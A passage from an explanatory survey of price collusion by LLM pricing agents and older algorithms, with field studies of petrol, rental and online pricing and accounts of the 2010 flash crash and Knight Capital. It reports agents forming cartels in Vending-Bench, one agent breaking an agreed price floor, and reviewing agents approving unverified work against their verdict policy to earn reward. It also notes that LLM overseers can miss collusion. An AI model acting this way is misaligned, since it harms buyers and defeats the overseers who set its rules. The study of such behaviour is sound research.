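| **Messages and overseer** | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| **Messages and pressure** | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| **Messages, overseer and pressure** | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

In sessions with messages, sellers got $2.81 more per lot but lost nearly half their sales, so they earned less in total. Buyers did much worse because they paid more and missed many worthwhile trades, and by the same rough method their total gain fell from about $980 to about $410. The effect on sellers' profit is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for sessions without messages runs from $385 to $919.

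Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as supracompetitive, but that benchmark is debatable. All five sellers and all five buyers are willing to trade at any price between $80 and $100, so in standard theory each of those prices is competitive. A price of $96 gives sellers more of the surplus, but tough bargaining alone could produce it. The sellers' messages and the lost trades are better evidence of collusion than the price.

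In the message, the chief executive threatened to have agents "decommissioned" if their margins were poor, and said that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades. An agent judged on average price has reason to refuse a low offer whatever the other sellers do. The pressure may therefore have made each seller hold out for higher prices without making them collude more, a possibility Agrawal and colleagues also raise.

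The overseer was another LLM that read the sellers' messages. Sellers knew about it and had been warned that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, all sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. Oversight brought the average price below the level in sessions without messages, but had almost no effect on the price when sellers were also under pressure. An overseer can also miss collusion, because neither messages nor stated reasons reliably reveal it. Sellers earned less with an overseer than with messages alone, so they would be unlikely to hire one. The market's operator would have to pay for it and have the power to restrict messages.

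The choice of model seemed to matter less. Sellers running on GPT-4.1 traded at an average of $91.44, compared with $88.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 for a mixed group. The mixed group earned the most, but the differences are within the margin of error. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar proposals from other models. In one, a DeepSeek R1 seller with a cost of $65 suggested that nobody ask for less than $66. If the others accepted, that would be explicit collusion, even with a floor only a dollar above cost.

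### Price floors that sellers agree on and break

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

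When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with equal costs and similar products would also charge the same price under full competition, so matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they are above the competitive level.

Anthropic attributes such behaviour partly to the agents' similarity, but similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could send messages, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

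Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has watched agents agree on prices in a longer simulation. In the single-player version, which Epoch AI describes in *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and handles stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees. According to BusinessDay, the agent is told to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year". In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

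In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" According to Claude World, all three rivals (another Claude model, a Google model and an OpenAI model) joined, and the agreed price for standard items was $2.50.

An agreement in July 2026 did not last as long. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, writes that Sol cut its price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. With customers split equally at $2.15, each agent would have made 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. At $2.14, Sol made 64 cents a bottle and might get most of the sales.

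Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents emailed each other under pseudonyms that hid which model each one was. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. This was a single contest, so Sol's narrow lead over Opus 5 is weak evidence about whether breaking the agreement was profitable.

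Newer models do not consistently collude less than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. A few weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

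Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as large. It therefore sent at least twelve times as many coordination emails, but formed only about twice as many cartels.

An instruction to do "whatever it takes" may encourage conduct that an ordinary business would forbid. The agents may also detect that they are in a simulation, where nobody can be hurt. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described how models had begun to factor the simulation into their business decisions. These results show that current agents can propose and join cartels without anyone suggesting it, but the results are a poor guide to how often agents would do so with real customers.

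### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

An operator who discovers a price agreement might remove the incentive for it, replace one of the agents, or erase the agents' memories. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested all three responses, but on agents that checked each other's work and did not set prices.

In each episode, two agents reviewed pieces of code and exchanged evidence in messages of up to 200 characters. The verdict policy allowed an agent to approve the other's work only if it had received the complete log. Every log was at least 2,000 characters long, so the policy permitted only rejection. But an agent earned 10 points for approving correct work or rejecting incorrect work, so approval usually earned more. Each agent's instructions were to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy".

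Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents approved. Once a pair had colluded in two episodes, he saved its history and continued from there under different conditions. He used 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents approved in the episodes that followed.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
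| **Reward stopped, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Unexplained 10-point penalty** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **One agent replaced, reward continued** | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| **One agent replaced, reward stopped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Both memories erased, reward stopped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing an agent after the reward had stopped ended mutual approval only because the newcomer always followed the rule. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve unverified work too. Among Gemini pairs, collusion formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

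Erasing both of the agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, but erasing only the chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not. Removing the cause of the collusion, by letting the agents send complete logs, also worked. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, agents that had colluded rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.

These agents had less reason to stop than a seller in a cartel would. After the reward ended, they lost nothing by approving unverified work, whereas a seller who keeps to a high price gives up the profit from undercutting in every round. The 10-point penalty only cancelled the 10 points for a correct approval. The cause of collusion in a market, the profit from high prices, would also be harder to remove. Erasing an agent's memory is possible, but its owner would lose what the agent had learned about customers and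 suppliers.

Cahyono also tried two market settings. New agents did not price competitively in either, so he could not tell whether high prices persisted because of an earlier agreement. He notes that collusion among pricing programs trained by Q-learning tends to break down when a new rival arrives.

### Published rules, with and without penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written prohibition on collusion with rules backed by automatic penalties. Two firms made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. One firm could make the first product for $40 and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. A product's price fell as total output rose. The agents running the firms could not send messages, and their goal was to "maximise long-run profit".

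The prohibition was an instruction to agents not to coordinate output, divide the market or restrict production. Under the enforced rules, a program checked the firms' output for suspicious patterns. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each arrangement 90 times, using three models in six pairings, and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 4.

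| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion rating** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with the highest rating** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Firms' total profit per run** | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the average rating for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Enforcement lowered the rating in all six pairings, but it took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. The notices to firms also told them to diversify their production, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions rather than the fines.

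A more serious weakness of the rating is that it measures how far each firm specialises in one product, not how much buyers pay. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for $63.33. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that the study replicates, firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities the price would be $57.50, so buyers would pay less than under competition even though the firms had divided the market.

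The profits raise the same doubt. Under competition, the two firms would earn a combined $2,889 a round, so the $79,829 they earned without rules equals about 28 rounds of competitive profit. Lin and colleagues ran their experiment for 50 rounds, and the agents in *Institutional AI* could see up to 30 rounds of history. Over either 30 or 50 rounds, the firms' earnings would average less than competitive profit. *Institutional AI* therefore gives good evidence that penalties change behaviour more than a written ban does, but it doesn't show that penalties would lower prices.

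A penalty deters collusion only if its size times the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the gain from colluding. The two bicycle dealers each gain $12.50 a week by keeping the price at $65. If an authority catches them in one week out of ten, each dealer's penalty has to be at least $125.

Firms have little reason to accept such a system voluntarily, since their profits were 16% lower under it than with no rules. A market operator could require it as a condition of entry, but would then need data on every firm's output and a way to avoid fining a firm that specialises because it is good at making one product.

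### A warning, a charge and a third seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies in the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues. Garra told two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run" and reused both versions of Fish and colleagues' instructions. The table calls the version that warned against undermining profitability "cautious" and the other "exploratory". Garra ran each combination seven times, and prices are averages over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

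| | Cautious instructions | Exploratory instructions | Competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| **Warning** | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| **Charge for high prices** | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| **Random third seller** | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

The warning told agents that the market was being monitored. It lowered prices under the cautious instructions, but six of the seven runs still ended above the benchmark. A warning is very easy to add, and the demand formula suggests that a seller could gain by adding one alone. If both sellers charge $1.73, each earns about $31 a round. If one seller alone drops to $1.58, it earns about $33, but if both drop, each earns about $27. Sellers who expect their rivals to follow would therefore rather leave the warning out.

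The second remedy was a charge based on Joseph Harrington's work on cartels. It rose with the estimated chance that an authority would detect the high prices and with the amount a seller had overcharged so far. Garra did not tell the agents about the charge. They saw only lower profits, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had worked out why. Prices under the cautious instructions fell close to the benchmark, although the charge took less than 5% of profit by the end.

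Such a charge requires a good estimate of the competitive price. Garra could calculate it from the demand formula, but a real authority would have to estimate demand and each seller's costs. If the authority was slow to notice that costs had risen, it would charge sellers for prices that were competitive. It would also need the legal power to collect the charge.

The third remedy added a seller that chose its price at random each round, centred on the old benchmark of $1.47. This lowered prices the most, but adding any seller increases competition, so the benchmark drops to $1.38. Someone must also supply the third seller's goods and bear any losses, and the existing sellers would have no reason to welcome it. Garra notes that prices below the benchmark may reflect excessive pressure. The study used one model and seven runs per combination, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

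### Platforms that favour sellers who cut prices

An online marketplace can influence prices by deciding which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. In their model, such rules can help buyers a great deal, even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. A platform needs little information to apply these rules, because it can see that a seller has cut its price without knowing what the competitive price would be.

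From simulations with Q-learning programs, they concluded more cautiously that lower prices might require rules that depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. To see why, suppose a platform shows buyers only the cheaper of the two bicycle dealers. The dealers could take turns being cheaper, with one asking $64 and the other $65 one week, then swapping prices the next. Each would sell a bicycle every other week, and the price would stay high.

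The platform could disrupt this by favoring whichever dealer cut its price first. If one dealer cuts to $60, the platform might keep showing that dealer even after the other matches it. Matching would no longer win back half the sales, so cutting first would become more attractive. Johnson and colleagues found that their more sophisticated rules worked in roughly this way, making it harder for the programs to rotate customers and share profits.

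Sellers would probably object to a rule that hides one of two equally priced offers, and buyers might lose some choice. But the platform can change its rankings without the sellers' agreement, and Johnson and colleagues found that doing so could raise its profits. Whether it does depends on how the platform earns money. A platform that takes 10% of each sale earns $6.50 from a $65 bicycle and $4 from a $40 one, so it gains from the lower price only if it sells at least 63% more bicycles.

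## Field data on pricing software already in use

In a simulation, researchers know which program sets each price and can calculate the competitive benchmark. Real sellers rarely reveal how they set prices, so researchers often have to infer from the prices which of them use software. They also have to rule out other reasons for a price rise. The software may forecast demand better, and firms that buy it may differ from firms that don't. Most of the software in the field studies is simpler than an LLM.

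### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public authority, which passes them on to apps and websites for drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017. The data covered about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting sales tax and the regional wholesale price from its pump price.

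No public list shows which stations used the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the final test. For each station, the team found the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: how many times a day the station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in summer 2017.

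A station might buy software when it hires a better manager, and the manager might be the reason its margin rises. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology, and its decision to do so should not depend on one station's manager. The researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

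Margins rose only at stations with a local competitor, although better forecasting should help stations without one too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted. The often-quoted figure of 28% comes from a 2020 draft by Assad. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated 38% for markets with two stations, or 3.2 cents a litre, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

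The 2021 draft also reports that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues think the programs learned during this time that undercutting is unprofitable. Stations in these markets became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase.

This pattern of price matching is weaker evidence of punishment than the response to a forced price cut in a simulation. Stations were classified as adopters partly because they reacted quickly to competitors, so some of the faster matching follows from the definition, although the difference between their responses to price cuts and increases does not. A station that cared only about today's profit would also lower its price when a rival did. Without sales data, the study could not test whether undercutting had become unprofitable.

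The adopters may also have changed something other than their software. The software company a2i Systems told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its product was available there. If a brand's headquarters began changing prices more often in 2017, its stations could show the same abrupt changes, and the brand's adoption share would not distinguish that policy from software. As a check, Assad and colleagues predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband, which cloud-based software needs, and got similar but somewhat larger effects. This answers the objection fairly well, because a new headquarters policy would be unlikely to vary with local internet quality.

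In March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the German economics ministry proposed that stations could raise prices only once a day but cut them as often as they liked. Siemroth (2026) predicts that the rule would lower prices in the morning, raise them in the evening and benefit the firms. The rule would still let software match a rival's price cut at once.

### Allergy drugs at five online retailers

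In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied sellers that react at different speeds. They collected more than 3.5 million hourly price observations for seven brands of allergy drug, including Allegra and Zyrtec, at five large online retailers. They inferred each retailer's pricing technology from the timing of its price changes. Each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, which differed between retailers (Brown and MacKay 2021). The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules based on their rivals' prices.

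In their model, this difference in speed can raise prices without collusion. For example, suppose two shops each pay $4 for a pack of tablets. A shop that charges p while its rival charges q sells 110 − 10p + 5q packs a day. One shop sets its price each morning, and the other has software that responds immediately.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's daily profit | Fast shop's daily profit |
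|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both set prices at the same time** | $10.00 | $10.00 | $360 | $360 |
| **Fast shop responds with its most profitable price** | $10.43 | $10.11 | $362 | $373 |
| **Fast shop always charges 50 cents less** | $12.75 | $12.25 | $383 | $423 |
| **One owner sets both prices** | $13.00 | $13.00 | $405 | $405 |

The slow shop charges more because it knows that the fast shop will match any price cut, so a cut will win few customers. With the 50-cent rule, the fast shop is always cheaper, yet both prices are close to the monopoly level. The rule works only if the fast shop sticks to it. Once the slow shop has set its price at $12.75, the fast shop could earn $447 that day by dropping its price to $10.69, but the slow shop would then have less reason to charge so much the next morning.

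Brown and MacKay call this outcome competitive because firms in their equilibrium do not punish one another for past price cuts. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that the outcome is a separate kind of harm to consumers. They describe a shopper who finds the same pack of Allegra for $17, $14 and $13 on three websites. The shopper assumes $13 is the competitive price, but all three prices may be above it.

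Such price differences could have other causes, including delivery terms and loyal customers. Retailers might also change prices at similar times because their costs have changed. Shared costs alone are unlikely to explain why firms change prices at regular but different intervals, a pattern that conflicts with the usual assumption that all firms set prices at the same time. But Brown and MacKay did not compare prices before and after a retailer bought faster software. Their data show that retailers change prices at different speeds and appear to react to rivals, while the conclusion that this raises prices comes from their model.

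### Marketplace sellers who reset their prices

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff compared prices before and after merchants started using repricing tools, which change a seller's price automatically in response to competitors. The merchants cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

Undercutting rules can push prices so low that nobody makes much money, so the companies that sell these tools developed *resetting* strategies. A seller using one regularly raises its price, hoping competitors will follow. Suppose the programs of two bicycle dealers take turns undercutting each other by $1 an hour until the price reaches $40. If one then raises its price to $65, the other moves to $64, because its rule is to stay $1 below its rival, and the undercutting starts again. The lowest price now averages about $52 over the cycle instead of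 staying at $40. A seller that resets at night, when few people are shopping, loses few sales by going first.

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. A market that went through the average fall and then the average rise would end up with a price about 0.6% above where it started. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of markets, but it suggests that a study of the first months after adoption could find a benefit to buyers that later disappears.

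Price cycles can also occur under ordinary competition. In a theory by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, sellers undercut each other until profits are so low that one gives up and raises its price. Musolff found that the data better fit a model in which merchants choose a strategy and let software carry it out. In that model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Cycles were fairly rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one merchant with a repricing tool. The model therefore describes what could go wrong if resetting spreads, and doesn't estimate typical prices.

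### Rental software in the United States

Rental software can raise rents by responding faster to demand or by making landlords act as a group. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tried to separate these two effects. They had yearly rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments.

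They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to find out when each management company began using pricing software and which product it chose, so they did not have to infer adoption from rents. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings used pricing software. The two main products were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017. Property managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the recommended rents. RealPage has faced many lawsuits, including one by the US Department of Justice that ended in a settlement in November 2025.

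If the software only helps landlords respond to demand, its users should lower rents faster in a recession and raise them faster in a recovery. Calder-Wang and Kim compared users with non-users in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the rent range. Users charged about 4% less in 2009 and about 3% more in 2015, when they also had slightly more empty apartments. The lower 2009 rents are good evidence of faster response, because coordination would have raised rents in a recession too.

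The higher rents in the recovery could come from either cause, so Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods. Where the share of apartments using the same software was ten percentage points higher, YieldStar users charged about 0.4% more and LRO users 0.7% more. Their occupancy rates were also about half a percentage point lower. Strong local demand could explain the higher rents, but it should have raised occupancy too. Higher local costs remained a possible explanation.

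To account for costs, the researchers estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. A building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3% of its demand, but if all the buildings in the data made the same increase together, they would lose only about 1.3%. A landlord who cares about the profits of other users would therefore choose a higher markup than one who cares only about its own.

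The researchers calculated both markups and subtracted each from the actual rent to get two estimates of a landlord's cost. True costs should not depend on factors that affect only the markup, such as how many similar apartments compete nearby. From 2009 to 2017, the costs implied by joint profit maximisation met this condition better than the other estimate did, both among YieldStar users and among LRO users. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products.

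They estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month, or about 1.4%, in 2019. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, but $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion. If users of both products had coordinated as a single group after the 2017 purchase, the average increase would have been $53 a month.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It used estimates from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, in which a 1% rent increase reduced demand by 4.8% if one building raised its rent alone and by 1.9% if all buildings did. The 2026 draft revised both figures, so the Council's results need recalculating.

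Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, whose work PYMNTS summarises, offer another explanation for the rental results. A landlord who fills an apartment today gives up the chance of a higher rent if demand turns out to be strong, so leaving it empty for a while can make sense. Software that accounts for this could produce higher rents and more vacancies without coordination. They also argue that fixed capacity could explain why the estimated effect is so small. When rival buildings are almost full, they cannot take many tenants from a landlord who raises the rent, so coordination adds little.

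Calder-Wang and Kim address part of this objection. In their model, a landlord's costs rise as the building fills up, and they argue that waiting matters less for a twelve-month lease than for a hotel room or an airline seat. But they acknowledge that the model leaves out decisions over time, and they warn against using the test where those decisions matter. Because their data are yearly, they cannot track how long a landlord keeps an apartment empty or how the rent changes in the meantime.

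Even if rents maximise landlords' joint profit, the software may not have been designed to do that. It could instead underestimate how strongly tenants react to rent. Landlords who pool data may also learn more about demand and change their rents without colluding. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effect of shared information from that of collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code, so they do not claim to know how the higher rents arose or whether anyone broke the law.

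### Newer field evidence

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), a study of Amazon, suggests that learning software can also lower prices. In its model, sellers choose both a price and how much to spend on advertising. When shoppers find searching difficult, the sellers' programs can coordinate on prices below the competitive level. This can happen, for example, if sellers stop outbidding each other for advertising and pass on some of the savings.

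The study also reports supporting evidence from Amazon data, but Zhao explains in slides on the work that the researchers used correlations between prices to infer who used pricing software. Two sellers with the same supplier might also change prices together, so the method could mistake some sellers who set prices by hand for software users. It also could not distinguish an LLM from a simple repricing rule.

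None of these field studies measures the effect of LLM-based pricing. The petrol data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before such systems were available to businesses. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey, reports that researchers still dispute how much of a threat self-learning software poses outside the petrol market.

### How the field results compare with the simulations

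The largest effect in the petrol data, a rise in margins of almost 40% when all local stations adopted pricing software, is similar in size to the simulated effects. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents that charged an average of $1.69 had margins about 47% above the competitive level. But the petrol figure is not a measure of profit gain, because it compares adopters with stations whose prices may already have been above the competitive level. It could therefore understate how far prices were from that level.

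The rental effect is much smaller. If a 1% rent increase reduces demand for a building by 3%, a landlord maximizing only its own profit charges a markup of about a third of the rent. An extra $25 a month then increases that markup by only about 4%. In most simulations every seller uses an AI agent, but only about a third of the apartments in the rental data used pricing software. The model also implies that 79% of tenants who left one of these buildings would choose a rental outside the data, such as a house or a flat in a small building.

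People can also overrule real pricing software, a possibility that simulations usually leave out. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that overrides and undercutting limited collusion when participants could choose whether to delegate.

The time scales differ even more. Petrol margins took about a year to start rising. In Lee's simulations with LLM agents, prices usually levelled off after about 30 rounds, or little more than a day at one price change an hour. Even at that pace, Q-learning from scratch could take more than a decade, so the petrol software probably did not learn that way while in use. Its makers describe training it on past data beforehand, which could have shortened the learning it needed once in use.

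Another difference is that petrol margins started at their usual level and rose later, while Lee's agents mostly opened with high prices and then lowered them. A real shop would probably give an LLM its current prices as a starting point, so the high opening might not occur. If it did, buyers would pay more from the first day, and a researcher looking for a gradual rise like the one in the petrol data could miss the increase.

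## Fast markets and automatic contracts: deals that bind before people can look

Margins at German petrol stations took about a year to rise after the stations adopted pricing software. But in financial markets, where programs have traded with each other for decades, a fault can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Investigators have reconstructed two such failures in detail, one of them almost second by second.

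### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The CFTC, the US futures regulator, wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and released it in September 2010. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the report's summary.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 in an earlier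 large sale.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so at 2:41 they began to sell heavily too. The fund's program aimed to sell about 90 more contracts for every 1,000 that the traders traded with each other, so it sold faster as volume rose. The price fell 3% in four minutes.

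Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price soon began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

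Shares had a separate crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move. Their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. While many firms held back, some sell orders could be matched only with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers that nobody expected to use. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

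The staff report describes no faulty program behind the crash, and it attributes only part of the selling to the mutual fund. By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the 80,000 that long-term sellers sold in total. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that he had contributed to the crash.

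### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, had a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg.

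In July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then began to fill customers' orders repeatedly, because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

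Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in about one second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

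The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Most of Knight's other trades stood because their prices were too close to normal to qualify for cancellation. Knight had to pay for millions of trades at fairly ordinary prices, whereas the 2010 sellers who received a cent a share got their shares back.

### Races measured in microseconds

Speed also makes trading more expensive, even when every system works properly. Suppose a trading firm offers a share at £10.00 and news raises its value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Firms that expect to lose some of these races charge everyone a little more to trade.

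Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured such *latency races* in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that included failed attempts to trade as well as completed trades. The average large stock had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, although many were longer. A typical race was worth only a couple of pounds, but they estimated that eliminating races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They extrapolated that races cost about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide.

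Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had proposed a remedy in 2015, the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects sealed orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at the single price where supply meets demand. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another has an advantage only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens one time in 1,000. Firms that receive the news in time have to compete by offering a better price.

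The drawback of batch auctions is slower *price discovery*, the process by which prices come to reflect news. With an auction every tenth of a second, news waits an average of a twentieth of a second for the next auction. Few long-term investors would notice, but traders who use one market's price to set another's would have older information. With one auction a minute, the average wait would be half a minute.

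A half-minute delay hardly matters in the sale of a second-hand bicycle. Batching would also suit shopping agents that favour the first offer they receive. But a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to inspect a deal, and a batch auction would not have stopped Knight's server from sending its unwanted orders.

### Trading halts

A halt stops trading long enough for people or programs to reconsider. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for anyone to review individual orders, but it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and let new buyers arrive. In the stock market, by contrast, individual firms paused their own trading to protect themselves, which left fewer buyers for everyone else. An AI company that suspended its buying agents after a fault might likewise leave fewer buyers in a market where other companies' selling agents kept working.

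US exchanges now set a moving price band for each share. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share normally stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, this rule caused nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold other shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of its holdings were not trading.

Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the markets closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

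### Programs that plan ahead

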